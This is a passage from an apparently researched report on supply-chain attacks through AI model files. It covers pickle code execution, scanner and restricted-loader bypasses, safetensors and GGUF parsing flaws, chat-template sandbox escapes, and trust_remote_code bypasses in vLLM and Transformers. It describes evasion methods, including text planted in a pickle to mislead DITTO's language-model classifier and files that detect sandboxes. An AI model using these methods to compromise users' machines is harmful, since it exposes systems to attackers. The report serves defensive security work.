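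The trouble began when the habit spread beyond these small teams. PyTorch made pickle part of its standard file format, which Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes as the default for PyTorch weights, and researchers began to publish the files for anyone to download. The field could have managed without pickle, since most checkpoints contain only arrays of numbers in simple containers, and Google's frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX, mostly use other formats. Made of Bugs says PyTorch became dominant because it was easier for researchers to learn and modify, which had little to do with how it saved files.

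People usually think of a downloaded model as data. Even if a company reviews a model's code and keeps using the same version, its software may still download the pickle file each time it starts. Anyone who can replace that file can make the software run code that the company never reviewed.

Trail of Bits raised these concerns with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021 and recommended a safer format. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding more warnings, but that users were responsible for deciding which models to trust. They also said that they checked submissions to PyTorch Hub, their catalogue of models, for quality and usefulness, but did not investigate the publishers or carefully audit the code. Trail of Bits considered this insufficient because many model users know little about computer security, and an attacker can tamper with a model file even when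 the published source code looks clean. PyTorch partly changed its position in version 2.6, which began using a restricted loader by default.

### How common pickle files still are

In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in nearly half of the popular repositories they examined on Hugging Face's hub, but Qin and colleagues found them in fewer than one in ten of those they examined.

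| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories examined | 16,661 of any age, in March 2025 | 10,023 created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Minimum popularity | At least 1,000 downloads a month | More than 1,000 downloads a month |
| How they identified pickle files | File extension | Hugging Face's scan results, or their own tests where there were none |
| Repositories with pickle files | 44.9% | 9.3% (929) |

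The difference suggests that pickle is becoming less common among new models, but it doesn't measure a decline. The first study includes a model published in 2021 if it is still popular, while the second excludes it. The share among all popular repositories could still have been far above 9.3% in mid-2026, because older models remain available. To measure a change, researchers would have to count the same kind of repository at two different times.

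The methods also differ, though probably not by enough to explain such a large gap. A file's extension doesn't reliably show what the file contains. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle and ruled out 580, or about 6%. Kellas and colleagues may have counted some such files by mistake. They may also have missed some files that do contain pickles, because they put extensions such as `.ckpt` and `.nemo` in a separate category.

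Kellas and colleagues also found that repositories with pickle files were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month, and the number was rising. But about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered the weights in safetensors, and many of these users probably never opened the pickle file. vLLM, for instance, looks for safetensors first. The other 400 million or so downloads were from repositories that offered only pickle, so they are better evidence that people still use the format. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickles.

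Both studies cover all kinds of models, including ones for images and speech, so neither gives the share for large language models. Developers released the main versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 in safetensors, and many people run language models from GGUF files. But well-known companies have published pickle files too. The 9,544 that Qin and colleagues found in recent repositories included some from NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

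### Why the old files remain

Converting a model can be difficult. Safetensors stores named arrays of numbers, which is enough for weights, but a pickle may also contain nested settings or objects that belong to a particular library. Whoever converts the model has to store these elsewhere and change the code that loads them. Kellas and colleagues cite several studies of compatibility problems in model conversion. Publishers also have no deadline for converting old pickles, because Python's developers have promised to keep them readable.

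People also keep using pickle files out of habit. PyTorch is still the main framework for developing models, and its users are familiar with its file format. Converting a working pickle file to another format takes the publisher time and mostly benefits other people.

Publishers often keep the pickle copy of a model after converting it to safetensors, so that older software can still load it. Meta did this with Llama 3.1. The pickle copy does no harm to users whose software loads the safetensors version, but software that supports only the older format will open the pickle. An attacker who gains access to the repository could target users of that older software by replacing only the pickle file.

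People who retrain a model can also add pickle files that the original release didn't include. Kellas and colleagues found retrained versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file recording the training settings. An engine doesn't need this file to run the model, but anyone who opens it with an unrestricted loader to see how the model was trained will run whatever instructions it contains.

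## How well do restricted loaders and scanners stop malicious model files?

Two kinds of tool protect people who open other people's pickle files. A restricted loader lets a file use only functions on an approved list and stops with an error if the file tries to use anything else. A model scanner inspects the file, usually before anyone loads it, and reports suspicious instructions. Either tool can let an attack through. A restricted loader may also block a harmless model, and a scanner may wrongly flag one.

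### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted loader is an option named `weights_only` in `torch.load`, the function that opens checkpoints. According to Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13 (2022) and made it the default in version 2.6.

Qin and colleagues reproduce the approved list from PyTorch 2.13.0. It contains a few of Python's own types, such as sets and complex numbers, and PyTorch's number formats, array types and internal functions for rebuilding arrays from stored numbers, which are all an ordinary checkpoint needs. The list has no function that runs a system command, executes text as code or opens a file, so a typical malicious pickle fails as soon as it tries to import one.

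An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine approved functions. Researchers have found such combinations for other restricted loaders, but both teams write that nobody has yet found one for PyTorch's list.

### Two flaws in the loader

The restricted loader has had serious bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only` turned on. It has a severity score of 9.3. Version 2.6.0, the first release to use the restricted loader by default, fixed it. The flaw was worst for careful users, who had turned the option on and may have opened untrusted files because they believed it protected them.

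The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, could let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and potentially run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* lists two missing checks. The loader accepted an instruction for adding entries to a dictionary even when the object wasn't a dictionary, and it didn't check that the number of elements a file declared matched the data the file contained. Both mistakes were in how the loader handled instructions and data it permitted, so a shorter approved list would not have helped.

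PyTorch fixed this flaw in version 2.10.0. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives it a score of 8.8 and notes that the attack requires user action, in this case loading the file. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation as of 30 January 2026. That was only three days after publication, so the assessment doesn't rule out later exploitation. As of June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed two releases of the operating system as having vulnerable PyTorch packages, PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0.

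### Harmless models that the loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restricted loader would block popular models. They managed to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, and compared the functions each file would import with the loader's approved list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that the loader doesn't allow. Users downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 functions caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

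The problem seems to be smaller for language models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested the loader on 3,000 of the most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face, and the loader rejected 54 (1.8%). The sample excluded models that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. This probably removed some files with unusual functions, so the rate for all text-generation models may be higher.

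When a restricted loader refuses a model, the user can add the missing functions to the approved list, but has to work out which ones are safe. Turning the protection off is easier, and some libraries do this for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, needs functions outside the approved list, so its loading command disables `weights_only`. Someone who follows the instructions for a Flair model may never learn that the protection existed.

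### A separate list for each library

PyTorch uses the same default list for every library. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which creates a separate list for each library by analysing that library's source code.

PickleBall starts with the definition of the kind of model the user expects to load. It finds the types of the model's parts, then of those parts' parts, and continues until it finds no new types. If a type has a special function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall approves that function. It produces a list of things a model file may import and a much shorter list of functions the file may call. For the image-recognition library YOLOv11, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries.

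PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle loader and enforces the lists. If a file imports something that isn't approved, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This matters because many models contain leftovers from training, such as settings or file paths, that aren't needed to run the model. Twelve Flair models loaded even though PickleBall's analysis had missed some of the functions they import.

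The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. It blocked every malicious model and correctly loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model, but loaded only 157 of the benign ones (62.3%). Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the models labeled malicious, ran it in a sandbox and found nothing wrong, so it was probably harmless.

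Both percentages depend heavily on which libraries were in the test. PyTorch's loader opened every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall opened only 4 of 12 models from YOLOv5 and 15 of 51 from YOLOv11. Those two libraries account for 44 of its 51 failures. It opened 182 of the 189 other benign models, or 96%.

Kellas and colleagues trace the YOLO failures to inconsistent names. PickleBall approves a component under its full name in the library, but the saved model uses a shorter name. Another difficulty, according to Qin and colleagues, is that some YOLO models use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, whether that part is a harmless setting or a dangerous function. A list of approved components must include `getattr` for these models to load, but including it gives attackers a useful tool.

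PickleBall adds little delay. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly. Users also have to know which library a file is meant for and what type of model it should contain.

### Why scanners' lists fail

Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them and look for suspicious functions. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, has a deny list of functions known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits' Fickling has an allow list and flags anything that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

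A deny list is never complete, because Python and its add-on packages offer too many ways to run commands or change files. Kellas and colleagues demonstrated this with two malicious files. One wrote to a file using a function missing from ModelScan's list, and the other reached a listed function indirectly. ModelScan missed both, and it missed nine of the 84 malicious models overall. Pradhan and colleagues found that most scanners now catch several older attacks because developers added functions to the lists after the attacks were published, but these additions block only functions that someone has already reported.

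Allow lists have the opposite problem of flagging too many harmless files. Fickling's default list contains only a few basic Python functions, and nearly every real model needs something else. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, it flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 benign text-generation models (94%), so users can learn almost nothing from a warning.

Both kinds of list judge a function mainly by its name, though the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. In their sample of recent, popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle files with a valid result from Hugging Face's scanner. Hugging Face had marked 21 of them "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 and found no malicious behaviour. Most contained YOLO models and used `getattr` to rebuild them. Hugging Face had marked another 2,998 files "caution", so about a third of the files carried a warning.

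A scanner also has to find the pickle. Model files can be archives or compressed files, which a machine-learning library may be able to open even when a scanner can't. Qin and colleagues used a previously published method to make seven malicious files of this kind. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling failed to analyse any of them. None of the three reported the files as safe, but a website that treats a missing result as a pass would let them through.

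*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) presents ModelTracer, a scanner that loads a model and records its calls to the operating system. An attacker can hide the name of a function, but the file still has to call the operating system to start another program. ModelTracer raised no false alarms in Kellas and colleagues' test, but it missed 40 of the 84 malicious models (47.6%). It checks for newly started programs, network connections and changes to file permissions. It does not check for file reads and writes, which are enough to steal or destroy data.

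ModelTracer also has to run the attacker's code, so it needs an isolated machine. Some of the files that Pradhan and colleagues made got past it by checking for signs of such a machine.

### What ShadowPickle did and did not break

Pradhan and colleagues' own attacks, published in July 2026, rely on a pickle's ability to call functions from other software on the user's machine. In all three variants, the attacker persuades the user to install or download extra code along with the model. Such instructions are common on model pages, so the request may not look suspicious. In the strongest variant, the extra package replaces a standard Python module that many tools allow. The pickle then uses only an allowed name, but that name now refers to the attacker's code.

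The researchers made 1,000 malicious models for each variant and tested them with five open-source tools. They report that the strongest variant evaded detection 63% of the time. This is an average of very different results:

| Tool | Strongest variant: models caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 39 |
| ModelTracer | 821 |
| Fickling | 1,000 |

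Fickling's perfect score means little, given how many benign models it also flagged.

The researchers also uploaded a few examples to four sites that host models. On Hugging Face, the strongest variant got past all five scanners, for a total of ten tools. The other three sites provided little evidence about how well scanners work, because ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for model files and OpenCSG had one but didn't scan the upload.

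CVE-2025-32434 got past `weights_only` before the attack by Pradhan and colleagues, who believe theirs is the first to do so. That vulnerability was also more serious, because the victim only had to load the file. The later attack, tested on PyTorch 2.9.1, works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's package. Someone who can get a victim to install a package may not need a malicious model, since the package can contain any code. The loader caught all 2,000 models from the attack's two weaker variants, which work only if the user turns `weights_only` off.

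The result does show that an approved name is only as trustworthy as the software installed under it. The loader caught 39 models only because of how the researchers had built them, and an adjusted version got through every time. The researchers then added a check that approved standard modules come from Python's own installation folder. With this check, the loader caught all 1,000 models in the original test and rejected no more benign models than before. But a malicious package already running on the machine might be able to tamper with the check too.

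### Judging how a function is used

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to solve the `getattr` problem by looking at what a file does with each function. It uses the machine-learning library's own code to find the pickle, so it opens the same packaging the library would. It then simulates the pickle machine, recording risky steps instead of carrying them out. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which classifies them as normal loading or an attack.

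In one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two, which showed the file passing code to `eval()`. In a YOLO model, the steps it kept showed `getattr` fetching an ordinary part of the model, and DITTO classified the file as harmless. Discarding routine steps improves accuracy as well as speed. When the researchers gave the language model the full record, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

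The researchers tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. It caught all 92 and wrongly flagged an average of 7 benign models (0.7%) over three runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.966 out of 1. The best rival, ModelScan, scored 0.776. ModelScan's score excludes the roughly one-fifth of files it failed to analyse, which works in its favour. However, the benign set included all 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe", which made the test harder for DITTO's rivals.

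Catching 92 out of 92 malicious files is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The choice of language model matters even more. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 files, although the files it missed were harmless demonstrations that did things like print a message. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes.

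DITTO is also exposed to prompt injection, which list-based scanners don't face, because an attacker can write text in the pickle to mislead the language model. In one preliminary test, the researchers added a note saying that the dangerous steps were part of normal start-up, and DITTO still identified the attack. One test can't show how DITTO would perform against an attacker who keeps trying different wordings.

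### The same tools on different tests

Two unrelated test collections are both named PickleBench. Pradhan and colleagues built theirs from models into which they inserted their own attacks. Qin and colleagues combined real models from Hugging Face with various known attacks and two new ones. The table shows how much the results depend on the test. In each cell, the first figure is the share of malicious files missed and the second is the share of benign files blocked or flagged.

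| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues, all three variants | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weights_only` | 0% / 37.7% | 32.0% / 1.8% | Not tested |
| PickleBall | 0% / 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelScan | 10.7% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Not tested | 100% / 0% | 0% / 28.7% |
| Fickling | Not tested | 0% / 94.5% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% / 0% | 10.6% / 0% | Not tested |
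| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% / 0.7% |

PickleScan missed every malicious file in one test but caught every one it could scan in another. Its false alarm rate ranged from zero to more than a quarter of benign files. It raised no alarms about Pradhan and colleagues' benign models, which is unsurprising because those models had already passed Hugging Face's version of PickleScan.

### Why most alarms are false

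Malicious models are rare, so even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Pradhan and colleagues report that ModelTracer found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900.

Let *p* be the share of files that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious files that a scanner catches and *f* the share of benign files that it flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the 12,793 models, assuming that exactly 14 are malicious and that both scanners catch all of them. The false-alarm rates come from Qin and colleagues.

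| | PickleScan | DITTO |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Genuine alarms | 14 | 14 |
| False alarms | About 3,200 | About 90 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | About 1 in 230 | About 1 in 7 |

At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to check DITTO's alarms and more than 500 hours to check PickleScan's. For half of its alarms to be genuine, a scanner could flag only about one benign file in 900.

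These figures illustrate the problem and don't predict what either scanner would find. ModelTracer probably missed some malicious models. If it missed 47.6% of them, as it did in Kellas and colleagues' test, the true number of malicious models would be about 27, and roughly one in four of DITTO's alarms would be genuine. Casey and colleagues studied the most downloaded repositories, and malicious files may be more common in obscure ones. Their study also covered formats other than pickle, so a pickle scanner might have fewer files to check.

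The least certain assumption is that the false-alarm rates would stay the same. PickleScan's 25.1% comes from 706 benign files that had either no valid result from Hugging Face's scanner or an "unsafe" label, so they weren't a random sample. Its rate was 28.7% on Qin and colleagues' whole collection, which wasn't a random sample either.

### What developers do with the warnings

Flagging a model helps only if people act on the warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%), spread across more than 5,000 code repositories.

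Many of these models may be harmless, because scanners often raise false alarms. A project that names a model may also load a safetensors copy from the same repository instead of the flagged file. But Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in the code that uses these models, and none of the patterns they found included a check of where the model came from or a step to make it safe. Developers often turned off security settings or relied on the library's defaults.

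PyTorch's change in version 2.6 probably helps developers who rely on the defaults more than another warning would, because they get the restricted loader without having to do anything. It doesn't help those who use an older version or a library that turns the protection off.

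## Are model files safe once pickle is gone?

Safetensors and GGUF, which many people now use instead of pickle, contain only data and can't call functions. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls safetensors "a de facto standard" for distributing open-weight models. An attacker can still look for bugs in the program that reads the file, or use other files in the model's repository, such as the chat template or the configuration file.

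### A safetensors file, byte by byte

According to the format description on Docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software, a safetensors file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of the header. The header follows as JSON text and lists the arrays in the file. The rest of the file is the arrays' raw numbers.

The library's source code, Docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, includes a complete file of 84 bytes as an example:

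| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The number 60 | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 9–68 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | The file has one array, named "test". It is a 2 × 2 grid of 32-bit integers and takes up the first 16 bytes of the data |
| 69–84 | Sixteen zero bytes | All four integers are 0 |

The library first reads the header's length and stops with an error if the header would exceed 100 million bytes or run past the end of the file. It then checks the arrays in order. Each must start where the previous one ended, and its size must match its shape. In the example, four integers of 4 bytes each need 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. Finally, the three parts must add up to the length of the file (8 + 60 + 16 = 84), so nobody can hide extra data after the last array.

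None of these fields gives an attacker a way to call a function. An array's name is a label that programs can look up, its number type must come from a fixed list, and its shape and offsets are whole numbers. The header can also hold notes, but only as text. If a publisher named an array after a dangerous Python function, the library would treat the name as text, because it never imports or runs anything named in the file.

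Because the format is simple, a safetensors file also can't describe how its arrays fit together. A program has to get the model's design from somewhere else, usually a configuration file in the same repository.

### What the auditors found

Hugging Face, Stability AI (which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion) and EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models) wanted to make safetensors their default format. They first ordered an independent audit from Trail of Bits, and two consultants reviewed the library in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) list ten findings in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and couldn't determine the severity of the last.

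Most of all, the auditors emphasised that the library accepted extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might read it as a harmless safetensors model, and another as a backdoored model for Keras, a different machine-learning library. A company that tested the file with the first program and deployed it with the second would have tested the wrong model. The auditors made four polyglots and hid them in their report, which opens as both a PDF and a ZIP archive. Hugging Face fixed the problem by making the library reject trailing data.

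Another finding was that the library multiplied an array's dimensions without checking whether the result was too large to store. Computers usually store sizes in a fixed number of bits, and a size that exceeds the maximum wraps around to zero and counts up again. An attacker could therefore declare an enormous array whose calculated size wrapped around to a small number and passed the checks. A program that later tried to read part of the array would reach past the end of the data. Rust checks for this and stops the program, so the result would be a crash and not memory corruption. The library now checks the multiplication as well.

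Some findings were about programs reading the same file differently. If a header lists the same array name twice, Hugging Face's library rejects the file, but many JSON readers silently keep either the first entry or the last. Two other programs could therefore load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation, but other developers don't have to follow it. Hugging Face's own code doesn't exactly match the description, which requires the header to begin with `{`. In the source code on Docs.rs, the developers have left that check commented out.

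Converting an untrusted checkpoint to safetensors can be risky, even though the resulting file may be harmless to open. The auditors also found that a script for converting old PyTorch files to safetensors opened them without a restricted loader, so converting a malicious pickle would run the attacker's code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function in Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, that used text from a checkpoint to execute Python code without properly checking the text.

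By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the tenth, which concerned arrays with no elements, because PyTorch produces such arrays and rejecting them would have broken existing models. The auditors also recommended replacing JSON and starting each file with a signature that identifies the format, but the format still uses JSON and starts with the header's length.

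EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, but says nobody can prove there are no flaws. The review was short, at two person-weeks, and although the auditors rated the library's memory safety "strong", they rated its arithmetic and data handling "weak". The loader's simplicity is a better reason for confidence. It reads a length, parses a list and compares some numbers, which leaves few places for a serious mistake. A backdoor trained into the weights would pass all these checks, because the loader doesn't examine what the weights do.

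### GGUF and the code that reads it

A GGUF file holds more than a safetensors file. Besides the weights, it contains the model's settings, its tokenizer and usually its chat template, so a user can run a model from a single download. Reading all this takes more code, and llama.cpp does it in C++, where a mistake can corrupt memory.

Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* describes an integer overflow in the llama.cpp function that reads GGUF files, the same wraparound that the auditors found in safetensors. Suppose a program stores sizes in a single byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255. A file declares 20 items of 13 bytes each, or 260 bytes in total. The total wraps around to 4, so the program reserves 4 bytes of memory. If it then copies in all 260 bytes, 256 of them overwrite whatever lies next in memory.

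Modern computers normally use 64 bits for sizes, so a total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps around, and the program reserves only the remainder modulo 2⁶⁴. No legitimate model comes near that limit, but an attacker can write any number in the file. The program has to check every addition and multiplication on numbers from the file for overflow before using the result to reserve memory.

llama.cpp's developers fixed the 2025 flaw but overlooked other calculations in the same file of code. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), published in March, describes how an attacker could get around the fix. An overflow again made the program reserve too little memory, and the next read from the model file then wrote at least 528 bytes past the end. The title of the advisory, reproduced in CVELogic's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), places the error in the calculation of the total memory needed. The developers fixed it in build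 b8146.

The attacker chooses the bytes written outside the reserved memory, which makes this flaw more useful to an attacker than one that writes random data. Using it to execute code would still be difficult. Ubuntu rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, but CVELogic, which also considers how likely attackers are to use a flaw, scores it only 31.9 out of 100.

The same kind of arithmetic mistake could crash a program using the Rust library, but in the C++ code it let a file's contents overwrite other memory. Neither format contains anything callable, so the difference comes entirely from the language of the code that reads the file.

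GGUF readers also ignore data that safetensors would reject. In November 2026, a researcher published a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the scan found five malicious GGUF repositories. Two models from one account had an 11-megabyte Windows program stored after the last array. An attacker can hide such a program in a model file, but loading the weights doesn't start it, so the attacker needs another way to extract and run it.

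### Why a chat template can run code

A chat template has to go through a conversation message by message, so developers write templates in Jinja, a small programming language with loops and conditions. Python programs usually run them with the Jinja2 library, which web developers also use to build pages. A GGUF file stores the template as text in its metadata, and llama.cpp's file reader treats it as text. But an engine that passes the template to Jinja2 runs it as a program.

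In an ordinary Jinja2 environment, a template can reach other parts of the running program, including functions that execute system commands. Every object in Python, even a short piece of text, has links to information about its own type, and the template can reach those functions by following such links. This design is reasonable for a website whose own developers write all the templates, but a model's template may come from a stranger.

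CVE-2024-34359 was a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The package took the chat template from the GGUF file and ran it in an ordinary Jinja2 environment, so whoever made the file could run code on the user's machine. The maintainers fixed the flaw in May 2024 by switching to a sandboxed environment.

Nearly two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, another popular inference engine. On 20 April 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reporting, published an advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-5760. SGLang's reranking service, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, ran the model's chat template without a sandbox.

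An attacker would publish a GGUF file with a malicious template and wait for an operator to load it in SGLang. When someone sent a reranking request, the code in the template would run with all the permissions of the SGLang server. Loading the model on a test machine would therefore reveal nothing suspicious unless the tester also tried reranking. The request doesn't have to come from the attacker, although CERT/CC considers servers that accept requests from untrusted networks to be at the highest risk.

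CERT/CC received neither a reply nor a patch from SGLang's maintainers before publishing its advisory. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests the maintainers have since fixed the vulnerability.

CERT/CC recommends replacing the ordinary environment with Jinja2's built-in `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`. This environment checks each property a template tries to read and each function it tries to call. It blocks access to Python's internal properties, so the template can't use them to get from a message to a function that runs commands. "Immutable" means that the template also can't alter the lists and dictionaries it receives.

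Sandboxing chat templates restricts developers much less than a restricted pickle loader does, because a template needs little beyond loops, comparisons and ways to join text, while rebuilding a saved model may require unusual functions from many libraries. But the sandbox protects only the computer and doesn't stop instructions hidden in a template from reaching the model.

### A setting that should require consent

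The `auto_map` field in `config.json` can point to a publisher's Python code. The software is supposed to run that code only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. According to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, companies write policies around this setting, and some automated tools search a company's code for places where someone has turned it on.

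The `trust_remote_code` setting protects users only if the software checks it every time it might load a publisher's code. vLLM's developers missed this check in the code for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano vision-language models. According to the project's advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-8FR4-5Q9J-M8GM* (2025), vLLM read the `auto_map` field in the configuration, downloaded the code it named and ran it, even if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false.

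The code could be in a different repository from the one the user had chosen. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448* describes how an attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to a second, malicious one. A user who inspected every file in the first would find a reference to the second but no malicious code. vLLM's developers fixed this in version 0.11.1.

Two more flaws in vLLM followed. According to OSV, the developers fixed the first, a broader problem with `auto_map` at start-up (CVE-2026-22807), before anyone reported the second, which was that two model implementations always left the setting on. Each fix still left another way for the publisher's code to run.

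### The Transformers flaw of June 2026

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security disclosed a similar flaw in Transformers on 4 June 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, let an attacker run code on a user's machine by adding one field to a model's `config.json`. The user only had to load the model with the standard command, and saw no warning.

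Three design decisions combined to cause the flaw. Transformers copied every field from the configuration file into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these internal settings determined which code computed attention, a central calculation in a language model. Hugging Face had added a feature that lets users download faster versions of this code from its hub. If the internal setting contained what looked like a repository name, Transformers downloaded the Python package from that repository and imported it, which ran the package's code.

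Transformers never checked `trust_remote_code`. Its developers had seen part of the danger, and the library already removed the internal setting when it saved a configuration and ignored a similar public setting when it loaded one. But it didn't remove the internal setting when loading, so an attacker could still supply it in a configuration file.

GCVE (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security narrows this to 4.56.0 and later, because older versions didn't contain the vulnerable code. The attack works only if the user has installed the optional `kernels` package.

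It is hard to say how many people were at risk, because the attack required an optional package, `kernels`. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. Both figures count downloads rather than machines, and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The larger figure probably overstates the exposure by a wide margin. Pluto Security argues that the requirement concentrated the risk on valuable targets, because `kernels` is common on the GPU servers that companies use to run models.

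CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 26 May 2026. Hugging Face released the fixed version on 4 March, three months before the public disclosure. Pluto Security found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix, and blames this partly on release notes that hardly mentioned the problem.

The severity scores are a poor guide to how this flaw compares with the one in SGLang. GCVE gives the Transformers flaw 7.8, and Wiz reports 9.8 for SGLang's, but both let an attacker run code only after the victim loads a malicious model. The Transformers score is lowered because the victim has to act. A score of 9.8 is possible only if the scorer assumes that the victim doesn't have to do anything.

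### More ways around the same setting

Several other flaws became public the same summer. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns LightGlue, an image-matching model that Transformers 5.2.0 supports. When a user loaded a LightGlue model with `trust_remote_code` off, the library read a second value for the setting from the model's own `config.json` and applied it to a component inside the model. The model's publisher could therefore turn the setting on for that component without the user's consent.

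In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. They too let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

A flaw announced on 1 September was less serious. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that when a model came with its own Python code for generating text, Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved that code to the user's disk before asking for permission. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the disk. CERT/CC warns that where models share cache locations, the library might run the file later, while loading a model that the user does trust. Hugging Face hadn't provided a patch when the advisory came out.

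These flaws have a common cause. Each new feature that can fetch code needs its own check, and a developer can forget the check or put it in the wrong place. According to CERT/CC, the other parts of Transformers that load publishers' code ask for permission before downloading any Python, so the developers knew the right order. A single loading function that every feature had to use would be easier to get right, though the Transformers flaw of June 2026 suggests that developers might not recognise a new feature as a way of loading a publisher's code.

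### The limits of a safe format for weights

A safe format for weights doesn't make a model repository safe. The attacks on `trust_remote_code` work just as well when every array is in a valid safetensors file, and a scanner that examines only the weights would find nothing wrong. When the configuration points to a second repository, even someone who carefully read all the Python code in the first would miss the attack.

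The setting also can't protect someone who turns it on for the wrong model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes malicious repositories that the security company JFrog found on Hugging Face in November 2026. Their configuration files used `auto_map` to point to a program that stole passwords and keys. The program would run before the software read any weights if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. One of the repositories contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

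## Can someone who reaches a server's internal connections take it over?

An attacker who can reach the connections between an engine's own processes doesn't have to wait for someone to load a malicious model file. In several popular engines, a single message to the right process was enough to run code on the server. The attacker's main difficulty is reaching those connections.

### Why the parts of an engine talk over a network

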